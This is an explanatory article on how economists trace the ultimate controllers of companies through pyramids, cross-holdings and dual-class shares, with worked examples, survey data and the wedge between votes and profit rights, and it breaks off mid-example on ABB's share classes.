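# Tracing ultimate control through ownership chains and pyramids

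## What it means to control a company through other companies

Ownership tracing identifies who controls a company when other companies hold its shares. The researcher looks up the shareholders, then the shareholders of those shareholders, and so on until reaching a person, a family, a state or some other body that nobody else controls. That last holder is the *ultimate controller*. Economists trace ownership to learn who runs a country's large firms. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), a set of standards that governments use as a benchmark for their own rules, authorities need to know who is behind the registered shareholders to detect insider trading, market manipulation and deals in which an insider has an interest on both sides.

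### Shareholders, directors and managers

A share normally carries a vote at the shareholders' meeting and a claim on part of the profits, the two rights that matter most for control. Someone with 10 of a company's 100 ordinary shares casts 10 percent of the votes and receives 10 percent of whatever the company pays out to shareholders. But companies can also issue shares that break this link, such as preferred shares, whose holders are paid before ordinary shareholders but usually have little or no vote. *Control rights* are the power to decide, usually measured by the votes someone holds. *Cash-flow rights* are the portion of a company's profits that belongs to a holder. Both can be held directly or through other companies.

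The board and the managers it selects normally handle a company's strategy and operations, because shareholders have different goals and time horizons and many business decisions cannot wait for a meeting. Under the OECD principles, shareholders vote on a few large matters, which are electing and removing board members, changing the company's founding documents, authorising new shares, approving the auditor, and approving exceptional transactions such as a transfer of assets that amounts to selling the company.

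Delaware, the US state where many of the largest American companies are incorporated, divides the powers in much this way. Under its *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who manage it. Every director must be a human being, not another company. The bylaws or the board determine how officers such as the chief executive are chosen. The holders of a majority of the votes can remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason.

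The power to remove directors has exceptions. When a board has staggered terms, with only some seats up for election each year, shareholders can usually remove a director early only for cause. When a company uses cumulative voting, a minority can put all its votes behind one candidate, and the majority cannot then simply remove that director. Directors also owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, according to Delaware's public guide to the law, so a majority holder cannot expect them just to follow orders. Still, whoever chooses the directors has a large indirect say in who manages the company.

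### A chain of three companies

The law treats a company as a person that can own things in its own name. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, illustrated this with Henry Ford, who could point to the many factories he "owned" but legally owned none of them. A corporation owned them all, and Ford and his family owned its shares. A company can own shares in another company just as it can own a factory. If company A buys shares in company B, A receives the dividends and the votes attached to those shares. A's board, or people who answer to the board, decide how to cast the votes because that decision is part of A's business.

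Now suppose a founder holds 51 percent of A, A holds 51 percent of B, and B holds 51 percent of C. Each share carries one vote, and unconnected investors hold the other 49 percent at every level. The founder has no shares in C, and her name appears nowhere on C's list of shareholders. She can nevertheless choose C's board:

1. At A's meeting her 51 percent outvotes everyone else, so she picks A's directors.
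2. A's directors decide how A votes its 51 percent of B, so they pick B's directors.
3. B's directors decide how B votes its 51 percent of C, so they pick C's directors.

If A's directors refuse to go along, she can replace them, and the new ones can replace B's directors, and so on down. The outside investors in C can all turn up, vote together and lose every time. Nothing in the argument depends on there being three companies. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, state the general condition: formal control reaches the bottom of a chain of any length as long as the stake at each level is at least half. (Strictly it has to be a little more than half, because a holder with exactly 50 percent can block the others but cannot outvote them.)

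Her power over C is a bit weaker than a sole owner's. Means pointed out that changing a company's charter or closing it down may take more than a simple majority, and an organised minority can challenge the majority at meetings and in court. With staggered boards, a change of direction could also take years to reach C. Her share of C's profits is much smaller than 51 percent, because the outside investors at each level are entitled to theirs.

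The founder's arrangement is a *control chain*, a sequence of holdings in which each company controls the next one down. It is also a *pyramid*, a control chain with outside shareholders at one or more levels. If she owned all of A, A owned all of B and B owned all of C, the arrangement would be a chain but not a pyramid. If C then bought 5 percent of A, that stake would be a *cross-holding*, a stake in a company that directly or indirectly owns part of the stakeholder. A *widely held* company has no shareholder with more than a chosen share of the votes, often 10 or 20 percent.

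Pyramids are common in much of the world. Bank and Cheffins (2010) describe wealthy families and successful entrepreneurs using them to control a large group of companies with a fairly small investment. The United States once had large pyramids too. By 1930 the Van Sweringen brothers controlled the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway through several layers of holding companies, which are companies whose main business is owning shares in others. The Chesapeake and Ohio in turn controlled a smaller railway. By Means's figures, an investment of under $20 million gave the brothers control of eight major railroads with more than $2 billion of assets. They controlled one of the holding companies, the Alleghany Corporation, with a large minority of its shares rather than a majority.

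### Berle and Means and the scattered shareholders

A minority of the shares can be enough to control a company when the rest are spread among thousands of shareholders. In 1932, Means and Adolf Berle, a law professor at Columbia University, examined this in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. The typical nineteenth-century business, they wrote, belonged to a few people who ran it themselves or appointed those who did, and it could grow only as large as their personal wealth allowed. Companies with tens or even hundreds of thousands of owners were taking its place, which raised the question of who controlled them.

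Means, who had published the fuller statistics a year earlier, answered by distinguishing ownership, control and management, which usually went together. Ownership is having an interest in the enterprise, control is having power over it, and management is acting for it. For practical purposes, he wrote, control lies with whoever has the "actual power to select the board of directors".

The Pennsylvania Railroad was Means's clearest case of what he called management control. A congressional committee had traced the real holders behind the brokers and nominees on the shareholder list. At the end of 1929 the largest, an employees' association, held 0.34 percent of the stock. The top twenty together held 2.7 percent, and no director held as much as 0.1 percent. A shareholder could stay at home, attend and cast a vote that counted for almost nothing, or sign a proxy form handing the vote to a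 committee that the existing management had appointed. The managers could therefore virtually dictate their own successors while owning almost none of the stock. The nearest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next pope.

Means had one good case for judging how large a stake a shareholder needs to overcome a hostile management. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5 percent of the Standard Oil Company of Indiana and had dominated it for years. When he asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign, Stewart refused and denied him the use of the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller then wrote to the shareholders himself, at considerable expense, and in March 1929 he won with 59 percent of all the votes outstanding. Means doubted that a man with less money and prestige could have done it with 15 percent. That seems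 right, and it makes it hard to infer control from the size of a stake alone.

He then sorted the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies by who ultimately controlled them at the end of 1929:

| Type of ultimate control | Share of companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 44% | 58% |
| Legal device (pyramid, non-voting shares, voting trust) | 21% | 22% |
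| Minority shareholder | 23% | 14% |
| Majority shareholder | 5% | 2% |
| Almost complete private ownership | 6% | 4% |
| In the hands of a receiver | 1% | negligible |

Means conceded that many of the percentages rested on "careful guesses". He had reasonably reliable information for nearly two thirds of the companies, and for the others he pieced together newspaper reports or relied on what Wall Street generally believed. But the main finding has plenty of room for error, since only 11 percent of the companies had a controlling person or group that owned half or more of the stock.

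Berle and Means thought this dangerous, mainly because of theft. Ma and Shleifer (2025) reconstruct their reasoning in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*. A manager who spends a company dollar on a needless luxury might get only a few cents' worth of enjoyment from it, so even a modest shareholding could discourage the waste. But if he diverts a dollar of profit to himself, he gains the whole dollar, and it would take very expensive incentives to deter him. Berle and Means therefore concluded that shareholders had to rely on the law. Their view dominated American thinking for about forty years, until economists began to trust market remedies such as takeovers and incentive pay more.

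Historians have since questioned how fully ownership and control were ever separated. Cheffins and Bank (2009) reviewed that literature in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* They agreed that American companies had followed no single pattern, but still found the separation a fair starting point for the United States.

### Looking behind the first shareholder

The Berle and Means picture of widely held companies is a poor starting point for most other countries. In *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998) studied the twenty largest listed companies (those whose shares trade on a stock exchange) in each of 27 mostly rich economies. When a shareholder was itself a company, they looked up its shareholders too, and continued as long as they found someone with over 20 percent of the votes. Only 36 percent of the companies were widely held, while families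 controlled 30 percent and states 18 percent. All twenty of the British companies and sixteen of the American ones were widely held, but hardly any were in Argentina, Austria, Belgium and Hong Kong. Among medium-sized firms, the widely held share fell to 24 percent. If anything, these figures understate family and state control, because the samples left out companies with no listed shares.

Looking only at a company's direct shareholders can miss the person or family who controls it. The controlling shareholder of Hutchison Whampoa, then the third most valuable company in Hong Kong, was Cheung Kong Holdings, another large listed company, with a 43.9 percent stake. The family of the businessman Li Ka-shing in turn held 35 percent of Cheung Kong. Neither stake was a majority, so the family did not have the guaranteed control that 51 percent at every level would give. La Porta and colleagues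 still counted the family as Hutchison Whampoa's controller, because 20 percent of the votes is usually enough for effective control.

Those data come from the mid-1990s, but more recent work also finds large shareholders and company groups in many markets. *The Great Pyramids of America* (Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues, 2013) notes that most listed American firms stand alone, while listed firms elsewhere often belong to groups in which one listed company controls others. *Corporate ownership and concentration* (Medina, de la Cruz and Tang) finds that such groups are dominant in several emerging markets and that state ownership is growing. In the United States and similar markets, ownership has instead shifted toward institutional investors such as pension and investment funds, which hold shares for large numbers of savers and so add another layer between those savers and the shareholder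 vote. Institutional investors now own nearly half of all listed equity worldwide, according to the OECD (2025).

When a trace ends at a person, it shows that this person could replace the boards below. That is *formal control*, the legal right to decide. Someone else may have *effective control*, which means actually determining what is decided. Means gave the example of a child who owns a business while a guardian has the power over it. The share register would list the child as the owner. An adult who inherits a pyramid and never reads its reports is in a similar position, except that she could choose to get involved at any time.

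Other traces end at a widely held company, with no person above it. La Porta and colleagues were unsure what to call a firm that such a company controls. One could say that it has no ultimate owner or that the managers at the top of the chain control it. Those managers were human in the companies that Berle and Means studied, but one cannot assume this where AI systems make a firm's day-to-day decisions. It is unclear whether finding a human at the top of a chain shows that a human is in control, and whether finding none means that nobody is in control or that the search missed whoever or whatever is.

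## Following votes upward to the ultimate controller

Whether a trace ends at a person depends partly on the researcher's rules for how many votes count as control and what to do when two shareholders both have enough. Most studies of listed companies settle these questions roughly as La Porta and colleagues did in their 1999 *Journal of Finance* study of 27 economies.

### The 1999 procedure

La Porta and colleagues counted votes rather than claims on profits because they were asking the same question as Berle and Means, namely whether shareholders or managers control large companies. In outline, they did the following for each company:

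1. List every shareholder with more than 10 percent of the votes.
2. If one of these is itself a company, find its major shareholders, then theirs, and continue until reaching holders whom nobody else controls.
3. Pick a control threshold, either 20 or 10 percent, and apply it at every link. A company's votes pass up to the holder above it only if that holder has more than the threshold.
4. For each holder at the top, add the votes it has directly to the votes of the companies it controls. If the total is over the threshold, that holder is an ultimate controller.
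5. If more than one holder qualifies, keep the one with the most votes.
6. Classify the controller as a family or individual, a state, a widely held financial institution, a widely held corporation, or "miscellaneous", which covers cooperatives, pension funds, employees, groups with no leading member and the like.

If nobody qualifies, the company is widely held.

Suppose company B has 23 percent of the votes in company A, and an investor has 19 percent of the votes in B. With a 20 percent threshold, the trace stops at B, and A counts as controlled by a widely held corporation. With a 10 percent threshold and the same shareholdings, the trace reaches the investor, and A counts as controlled by a person.

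Some companies are easy to classify. At Microsoft, Bill Gates held 23.7 percent of the votes, his co-founder Paul Allen 9 percent and Steven Ballmer 5 percent, so Gates was the controller at either threshold. The Li family controlled Hutchison Whampoa through a chain of two stakes, both well above 20 percent. Counting Hong Kong Electric, the family controlled three of Hong Kong's twenty largest listed companies.

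La Porta and colleagues started with the countries with the highest income per head and dropped those without a significant stock market, such as Kuwait. Their main sample had 540 companies, twenty per economy, based on market values at the end of 1995. They also took up to ten medium-sized companies per country, with market values just above $500 million, because the largest companies in a small country may be much smaller than those in the United States. They excluded any company in which a single foreign company directly controlled at least half the votes.

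Most of the ownership data came from 1995 and 1996. La Porta and colleagues collected them from annual reports, regulatory filings, national handbooks and company websites, and had to compromise where disclosure was poor. In Greece they took the twenty largest companies for which they could find any ownership data. For the Korean business groups they used a source with 1984 data because Korean scholars had told them it was the best.

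### Samsung, Allianz and Electrabel

Samsung Electronics was widely held at a 20 percent control threshold but family-controlled at a 10 percent threshold. Lee Kun-Hee, the chairman of the Samsung group, held 8.3 percent of its votes in his own name. He also held 15 percent of Samsung Life, which held 8.7 percent of Samsung Electronics, and 14.1 percent of Cheil Jedang, which held another 3.2 percent. His stakes in Samsung Life and Cheil Jedang gave him control of both at the 10 percent threshold but not at 20 percent, so their votes in Samsung Electronics are added to his only at the 10 percent threshold.

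Adding 8.3, 8.7 and 3.2 gives 20.2 percent, which would be enough even under the stricter rule, so Lee failed to qualify only because of the test at each link. The procedure uses the same threshold for both tests, but a holder might well need a larger or smaller stake to dominate a holding company than to dominate the company below it.

Tracing the votes in Allianz, the most valuable company in Germany, leads back to Allianz. Its largest shareholder was the reinsurer Munich Re, with 25 percent, and Allianz in turn held 25 percent of Munich Re. Allianz also held 22.5 percent of Dresdner Bank, which held another 10 percent of Munich Re. La Porta and colleagues thought Allianz could be classified as widely held, controlled by a widely held financial institution, or miscellaneous. They chose widely held because Allianz arguably controlled its own controlling shareholder. The choice hardly affects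 the totals, since only four companies in the sample, including Munich Re, were this ambiguous. The circular ownership gave Allianz's managers some influence over the largest block of votes on their own reappointment.

Electrabel, the largest listed company in Belgium, had two possible controllers. Its largest shareholder was Powerfin, with 26.3 percent. Another company, Tractebel, owned 60 percent of Powerfin and 16.2 percent of Electrabel directly, so whoever controlled Tractebel had over 42 percent of Electrabel's votes. Two chains led up from Tractebel:

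- Générale de Belgique held 27.5 percent of Tractebel directly and another 8 percent through a company called Genfina. Compagnie de Suez, a widely held French financial institution, owned 49.4 percent of Générale de Belgique.
- Electrafina held just under 20 percent of Tractebel. Groupe Bruxelles Lambert held 46.6 percent of Electrafina, Pargesa held 49.7 percent of Groupe Bruxelles Lambert, and the Belgian Frère family controlled Pargesa.

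La Porta and colleagues conceded that the Frères could also be seen as Electrabel's owners. But they kept only the largest controller, so they classified Electrabel as controlled by Suez. If the stakes in Tractebel had been somewhat different, the ultimate controller would have been a family instead of an institution that nobody controlled.

Recording only the largest controller loses some information, though usually not much. In 75 percent of the large companies with a controller, no other shareholder had 10 percent of the votes through a separate chain. In the other 25 percent, a second large shareholder could monitor the first and perhaps resist it.

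### Results at 20 and 10 percent

The procedure gave these averages, with each country counting equally:

| Ultimate controller | Large companies, 20% | Large companies, 10% | Medium companies, 20% | Medium companies, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (widely held) | 36% | 24% | 24% | 11% |
| Family or individual | 30% | 35% | 45% | 53% |
| State | 18% | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| Widely held financial institution | 5% | 8% | 4% | 6% |
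| Widely held corporation | 5% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Miscellaneous | 5% | 9% | 8% | 12% |

Lowering the threshold reduces the number of widely held companies by a third in the sample of large companies and by more than half in the sample of medium-sized ones. The effect varies a lot by country. The lower threshold changes nothing among large American companies, but it cuts the widely held share of medium-sized British companies from 60 percent to 10 percent. Britain's reputation for scattered ownership therefore depends heavily on the size of the companies and the threshold used.

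When the threshold for control was lowered to 10 percent, the share of large Japanese companies classed as widely held fell from 90 to 50 percent. Few of the reclassified companies were controlled by a family or a state, and most moved to the miscellaneous category. For example, four financial companies in the Mitsui group together held 12.1 percent of Toyota, so the group counted as its controller, although it had no dominant member.

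A lower threshold also lets a trace continue past a company where it would otherwise have stopped. That is probably why the share of large companies ending at a widely held corporation fell from 5 to 4 percent, even as every other kind of controller became more common. In Spain, two of the twenty large companies ended at a widely held corporation with a 20 percent threshold, and none did with a 10 percent threshold.

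The choice of threshold affects the percentage of widely held companies more than it affects the comparison between groups of countries. La Porta and colleagues expected widely held companies to be more common where the law protects small shareholders well, since a founder there has less to fear from giving up control. With a 20 percent threshold for control, 48 percent of large companies were widely held in the countries with better protection and 27 percent in the others. With a 10 percent threshold, the figures were 34 and 16 percent.

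### Tracing tens of thousands of companies

Twenty companies are too small a sample to show much about a country with thousands. Other researchers soon traced control in larger regional samples, including 2,980 companies in nine East Asian countries and 5,232 in thirteen Western European ones. *Corporate Control Around the World* (Aminadav and Papaioannou, 2019) covered 42,720 listed companies in 127 countries between 2004 and 2012. The *Journal of Finance* published the study in 2020.

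They began with Orbis, a commercial database of company ownership that records voting rights. For 10,857 listed companies Orbis did not lead to an ultimate controller. To fill the gaps they gathered information on close to 7,000 unlisted companies from regulators, government publications, financial data providers and news sites. They then applied the 20 percent threshold and also looked for *blocks*, stakes of more than 5 percent, in the companies that had no controller. The results for 2012 cover 26,843 companies in 85 countries:

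| Ultimate controller in 2012 | Share of companies | Share of market value |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no block above 5% | 9% | 15% |
| None, but at least one block above 5% | 45% | 43% |
| Family or individual | 16% | 15% |
| Unlisted company with unidentified owners | 16% | 4% |
| State | 5% | 14% |
| Widely held unlisted company | 3% | 3% |
| Widely held listed company | 7% | 6% |

By this count 46 percent of listed companies had a controller, compared with 64 percent of large companies in the 1990s study. The figure is lower because the count includes many American, Canadian and British companies, and controllers are unusual in those countries. When Aminadav and Papaioannou averaged by country instead, the figure was 63 percent. The close match is partly luck, given how different the samples are, but it suggests that the 1990s results for the twenty largest companies in rich countries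 were not wildly misleading.

Few companies without a controller had widely scattered shareholders, since more than 80 percent had at least one block above 5 percent. The Pennsylvania Railroad had no large shareholder in 1929, which would put it in a small minority today.

In about a third of the controlled companies, Aminadav and Papaioannou traced control to an unlisted company whose owners they could not identify. They think most of these belong to families or individuals, which would roughly double the family share. That is plausible, since the companies tend to be small and earlier researchers made the same assumption, but the trace did not confirm it.

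More recent worldwide figures are patchier. Fonseca, Nikalexi and Papaioannou (2023), in *The globalization of corporate control*, applied the same 20 percent rule to 21,709 listed companies in 81 jurisdictions in both 2012 and 2019. They found a controller of known nationality for 10,100 companies in 2012 and 12,479 in 2019, though some of the increase may reflect better information rather than more control. In 2019, about 15 percent of the controlled companies had a controller or an immediate main shareholder in a tax haven. Fonseca and colleagues call this a lower bound because they recorded the nationality of only the first and last links in each chain.

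Large shareholders seem to be gaining ground. Londero's *How Are Shareholder Rights Evolving* reports OECD data showing that the three largest shareholders now hold over half the equity in nearly half of all listed companies. This figure doesn't depend on a control threshold, but it also doesn't show whether the three act together or who ultimately controls them.

Most companies are unlisted. Europe has the best records on these companies because they must report their shareholders to business registers there. In *Mapping Corporate Ownership and Control Changes for Public and Private Companies*, Croci, Viola and Cupelli (2025) used a 25 percent threshold to identify controllers for 375,634 European companies outside finance between 2015 and 2022. Families and industrial companies each accounted for over 40 percent of the controllers, financial firms for about 10 percent and states for about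 5 percent.

Croci and colleagues also show how much database errors can affect results. In the raw data, 13.5 percent of companies appeared to change controller each year. The figure fell to 11.7 percent after they made the spelling of owners' names consistent. They then ignored changes in which the old controller reappeared within three years, since people rarely sell control and buy it straight back. This lowered the figure to 8.2 percent. Using the raw data would therefore have overstated the number of changes by 64 percent.

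### Why 20 percent?

La Porta and colleagues had some evidence for their view that 20 percent of the votes is usually enough for control. In at least 69 percent of the large companies that a family controlled, a family member was the chief executive, chairman, honorary chairman or vice-chairman. Controllers also rarely faced another large shareholder. The 10 percent threshold was chosen for more practical reasons, since 10 percent is still a significant share of the votes and most countries require shareholders to disclose their stakes at that level or a lower one.

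Neither argument shows that control begins at 20 percent, and some shareholders have clearly controlled firms with less. Aminadav and Papaioannou mention Gerald Schwartz, who controlled the Canadian investment firm Onex with about 13 percent of the votes because everyone else held far less. By most accounts, an investor group called Blue Capital controlled the French retailer Carrefour with 16.4 percent. In the 1990s sample, Peter Munk ran both the gold producer Barrick Gold and the holding company that owned 16.3 percent of it, yet Barrick counts as widely held under the 20 percent threshold.

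The opposite error occurs when a company has several large shareholders. At the Russian gas producer Novatek, Leonid Michelson had about 28 percent, Volga Group 23 percent, Total 16 percent and Gazprom 9.4 percent. Michelson passes the 20 percent test, but any two of the other three could outvote him or come close.

To see how often such cases arise, Aminadav and Papaioannou compared the 20 percent rule with a voting-power index, which calculates how often a shareholder's votes would be decisive given everyone else's stakes. The two methods agreed on 90.4 percent of companies in 2012. Another 7.2 percent were like Onex, with a controller under the index but no shareholder above 20 percent. Only 636 companies, or 2.4 percent, were like Novatek, with a controller under the rule but none under the index. Both methods found that controlled companies were more common in countries with French-style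 civil law than in common-law countries, by 34 percentage points under the 20 percent rule and 28 points under the index.

This is reassuring for anyone counting thousands of companies, but it is weaker evidence about who controls them, because both methods start from the same voting stakes. If Schwartz had 13 percent of Onex but never attended a meeting, neither method's result would change. Testing a threshold properly would require evidence about contested decisions, such as Rockefeller's fight to remove the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, and such evidence is much scarcer than shareholding data.

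Other researchers and companies use 25 or 30 percent, which makes their results hard to compare. MSCI's *How Ownership Can Shape Outcomes* (2025) counts a company as controlled if its largest shareholder or group has at least 30 percent of the votes, and as widely held if nobody has more than 10 percent. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, found that 36 percent of the companies in its world index were controlled in July 2025 and 30 percent were widely held, down from 43 percent in 2015. The remaining third or so had a largest shareholder between the two limits, and counting them as controlled would raise the share of large listed companies with a controller from 36 to 70 percent.

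With a fixed threshold, a small change in a stake can also change a company's category. Aminadav and Papaioannou followed 9,957 companies from 2004 to 2012, and 2,971 of them moved between widely held and controlled at least once. Some did gain or lose a controller. But under a 20 percent threshold, a founder whose stake falls from 20.5 to 19.5 percent stops counting as a controller, just like one who sells everything.

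*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026), a review of ways to measure power, criticizes fixed thresholds more broadly for giving a static and hierarchical view and for overlooking minority shareholders and intermediaries who may have influence where ownership is fragmented. The criticism seems fair. A 20 percent rule is a reasonable way to describe a country's companies, but finding out who controls a single company requires looking at who else has votes and whether they use them.

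### Treating a family as one person

La Porta and colleagues assumed that every family owns and votes its shares collectively. Without an assumption like this, three siblings with 8 percent each would be missed at both thresholds, although together they have 24 percent and may well run the company.

Working out which shareholders belong to the same family is a big job across 42,720 companies. Aminadav and Papaioannou used name-matching software and manual checks to sort 63,839 individual shareholders into 20,334 families. They pooled each family's votes because relatives typically vote together, but acknowledged that this could combine relatives who were in dispute. Keeping the votes separate would have misclassified companies that families do control. Relying on surnames can also miss relatives. When La Porta and colleagues counted family members in management, they missed chief executives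 who had married into the family and had a different name.

The Agnelli family, who controlled the Italian carmaker Fiat, are an example of what the assumption can hide. Giovanni Agnelli held 36 percent of Giovanni Agnelli & Co., a family company near the top of the chain. Nine other relatives or branches of the family, including the heirs of Giovanni Nasi and the Camerana and Rattazzi families, held most of the rest, and none had more than 11 percent. Agnelli's stake alone would pass the 20 percent test. But his relatives could have outvoted him if they had united, so it may be more accurate to name "the Agnelli family" as the ultimate controller. That answer is less complete, however, because it leaves out how the family reached its decisions.

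### When the chain does not end at a person

At either threshold, about two thirds of the large companies in the 1990s sample were widely held or had a state, a company, a fund or a group as their ultimate controller.

Deutsche Bank held 24.4 percent of the votes in Daimler-Benz, the German carmaker. The bank's own largest shareholder, Allianz, held only 5 percent, so the chain stopped at Deutsche Bank at either threshold. Going on to Allianz would not have helped, since it had no controller either. But the bank's managers, or people answering to them, decided how to vote the 24.4 percent. They probably had more influence than that stake gave them, because German banks could also vote shares they kept for brokerage clients. La Porta and colleagues left those votes out.

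La Porta and colleagues gave widely held corporations and widely held financial institutions their own categories because, they reasoned, the managers of such a parent are not accountable to any ultimate owner. In that respect Daimler-Benz resembled a widely held company. But it also had a shareholder with a quarter of the votes, whom its managers could not ignore, whereas the managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad could ignore their shareholders. Classifying Daimler-Benz either as widely held or as having an ultimate owner would have settled by definition whether managers without an owner above them count as controllers.

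States are a separate category because, although a state's stake is concentrated like a family's, politicians can use the company for political ends while the public pays for the losses. "The state" here means whichever ministry or agency votes the shares. Aminadav and Papaioannou also included municipalities and sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, in the state category. The miscellaneous category is even more varied and includes companies controlled by funds, employees, non-profit organisations or their own subsidiaries.

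Finding the people behind a company is much harder when the search covers every large shareholder instead of only the controller. In *What we don't know about corporate ownership*, Pober tried to find the real owners behind the ten largest shareholders of 500 of the world's largest multinationals, and could identify them for only 5.8 percent of the 4,973 ownership chains. Over 80 percent of the shareholders were institutional investors, such as the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The fund manager usually casts the votes, so a complete list of the savers behind a fund would show whose money was at stake but not who decided how to vote the shares.

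## How pyramids and share classes separate votes from profits

When a fund manager votes shares on behalf of savers, the manager controls the votes and the savers receive the profits. Founders and families can arrange a similar split, keeping most of the votes in a company while outside investors put up most of the money. Economists call the gap between a holder's control rights (votes) and cash-flow rights (claim on profits) in a company the *wedge*. They study it because someone with many votes and a small claim on profits can make decisions whose costs fall mainly on other shareholders.

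### Multiplying along a path and adding the paths

Multiplying the stakes along each ownership path from a person to a company, then adding the results, gives that person's cash-flow rights in the company. The founder holds 51 percent of A, which holds 51 percent of B, which holds 51 percent of C. If C pays out $100, B receives $51. If B passes all of that on, A receives $26.01, and if A does the same, the founder receives $13.27. Her share of C's profits is therefore 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13.3 percent, although she controls 51 percent of C's votes, a wedge of about 38 percentage points.

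Each further level roughly halves her share. It would be 3.5 percent at the bottom of a chain of five companies and about 0.1 percent at the bottom of a chain of ten. She may receive less than her share of the profits, because the boards along the way may keep the money instead of paying it out.

Lee Kun-Hee's share of Samsung Electronics' profits was the sum of his stakes through each ownership path. He held 8.3 percent directly. His stake in Samsung Life gave him another 1.3 percent (15 percent of 8.7 percent), and his stake in Cheil Jedang gave him 0.45 percent (14.1 percent of 3.2 percent). Cheil Jedang also owned 11.5 percent of Samsung Life, which gave him a further 0.14 percent. The total is about 10.2 percent of the profits, roughly half the 20.2 percent of votes that he and the two companies held. These figures assume one vote per share and leave out some smaller indirect stakes.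 When companies own shares in each other, the number of paths is infinite, and one has to solve a set of equations instead.

### Dual-class shares, pyramids and cross-holdings

Bebchuk and colleagues analyse how pyramids, cross-holdings and dual-class shares let someone securely control a company while holding a small claim on its profits. They prove that a pyramid or a set of cross-holdings can make the controller's share of the profits, which they call α, as small as the controller likes. Dual-class shares can obviously do the same.

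A company with dual-class shares issues one class with more votes than another. If 10 percent of the shares carry all the votes and the founder buys only those, she has complete control but her share of the profits, α, is 10 percent. The Wallenberg family in Sweden came close to this. In figures from 1990, their main holding company, Investor, had about 95 percent of the votes in the appliance maker Electrolux but less than 7 percent of its equity. Family trusts had 40 percent of Investor's votes and about 20 percent of its equity, so their share of Electrolux's profits through Investor was below 1.4 percent.

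A pyramid needs several companies but only one class of shares. If the controller holds a fraction s₁ of company 1, company 1 holds s₂ of company 2, and so on down to company n, then

α = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.

Her control is secure only if each stake is at least half, so the lowest possible α is 0.5ⁿ, or 12.5 percent with three companies and less than 1 percent with seven.

With cross-holdings, the controlling votes are spread around the group. Suppose two identical companies each own a fraction h of the other, and the controller owns a fraction s of each. She is safe if s and h add up to more than half, because the boards she has chosen vote the cross-held shares for her. Each company pays some of its profits to the other, which pays some of that back, until all the money has reached either the controller or the outside investors. They divide it in proportion to their own holdings, which gives

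α = s / (1 − h).

To bring α down to 10 percent, she needs about 5.6 percent of each company, with each company owning a little over 44.4 percent of the other.

The Thai group Charoen Pokphand (CP) combined cross-holdings with a pyramid. It owned 33 percent of CP Feedmill and 2 percent of CP Northeastern, and Feedmill owned another 57 percent of Northeastern. Together CP and Feedmill had 59 percent of Northeastern's votes, but CP's share of the profits was about 21 percent (2 percent plus 33 percent of 57 percent). Feedmill also owned 60 percent of Bangkok Agro-Industrial, which held 5 percent of Feedmill. This cross-holding slightly raised CP's share of Northeastern's profits.

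### How a small profit share changes decisions

A controller can get benefits from a company that other shareholders do not, such as a generous supply contract for another business she owns. Economists call these *private benefits of control*. Suppose the founder can gain $1 million by awarding such a contract at C's expense. She bears only 13.3 cents of each dollar that C loses, so she comes out ahead as long as C loses less than about $7.5 million. The contract could therefore destroy up to about $6.5 million of value, net of her gain.

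Bebchuk and colleagues put this more generally. A controller will choose a worse project over a better one whenever the difference in total value is less than (1 − α)/α times the extra private benefit. For chains of 51 percent stakes, the formula gives:

| Companies in the chain | Founder's share of the last company's profits | Value she would destroy for $1 of private benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | up to $0.96 |
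| 2 | 26.0% | up to $2.84 |
| 3 | 13.3% | up to $6.54 |
| 4 | 6.8% | up to $13.78 |
| 5 | 3.5% | up to $27.98 |

The controller's incentives worsen faster than the profit share shrinks, and they also affect which assets the company keeps. If an asset gives the controller private benefits worth 5 percent of its value, a controller with half the profits won't sell it for less than 5 percent above its value, while one with a tenth of the profits will require at least 45 percent above. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore expect companies whose controllers have a small share of the profits to hoard cash and grow into conglomerates.

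Separating votes from profits can also block sales of control that would make the company more valuable. Some legal systems require a buyer to offer every shareholder the same terms as the controller. Under that rule, a controller with 20 percent of the profits and private benefits worth just over a quarter of the company's value would turn down a buyer who could double what the company is worth.

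Someone who controls a company's votes but has a small share of its profits is hard to remove and bears little of any loss her decisions cause. The managers of a widely held company may own even less of it, but a takeover or a shareholder revolt can remove them. A majority owner is also hard to remove, but she bears at least half of any loss.

These calculations show a controller's incentives, but she may have reasons not to act on them. A family that wants to sell more shares later needs a reputation for treating investors decently, and in some countries minority shareholders can go to court. Bebchuk and colleagues mention the Russian firm Menatep, which was accused of stripping profits from subsidiaries of the oil company Yukos. When Menatep bought another oil company, the shares of that company's subsidiary Tomskneft fell sharply. They also find it puzzling that these structures are more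 common in countries with weak law, since one might expect fewer there if weak law makes them costlier for investors.

### Barrick Gold and ABB

Peter Munk controlled Barrick Gold through a holding company, Horsham, and its share classes. According to La Porta and colleagues, he held 79.7 percent of Horsham's votes but only 7.3 percent of its capital. Horsham owned 16.3 percent of Barrick's votes and capital. Munk therefore controlled 16.3 percent of Barrick's votes with a claim to only about 1.2 percent of its profits (7.3 percent of 16.3 percent).

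Most of that gap comes from Horsham's share classes. If every Horsham share had carried one vote, Munk would have needed half its capital for secure control, and his share of Barrick's profits would have been about 8 percent. With his actual share, the formula above implies that he could have gained by destroying up to $83 of value for each dollar of private benefit. The ownership data contain no evidence that he did so, and as Barrick's founder, chairman and chief executive he had other reasons to care how the company did.

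ABB, the engineering company, illustrates a measure that La Porta and colleagues used for share classes: the smallest percentage of a company's capital that could buy 20 percent of its votes. ABB had two kinds of shares:

- 24,345,619 shares with a tenth of a vote and a par value (the nominal amount assigned to a share) of 50 Swedish kronor
- 66,819,757 shares with one vote and a par value of 5 kronor

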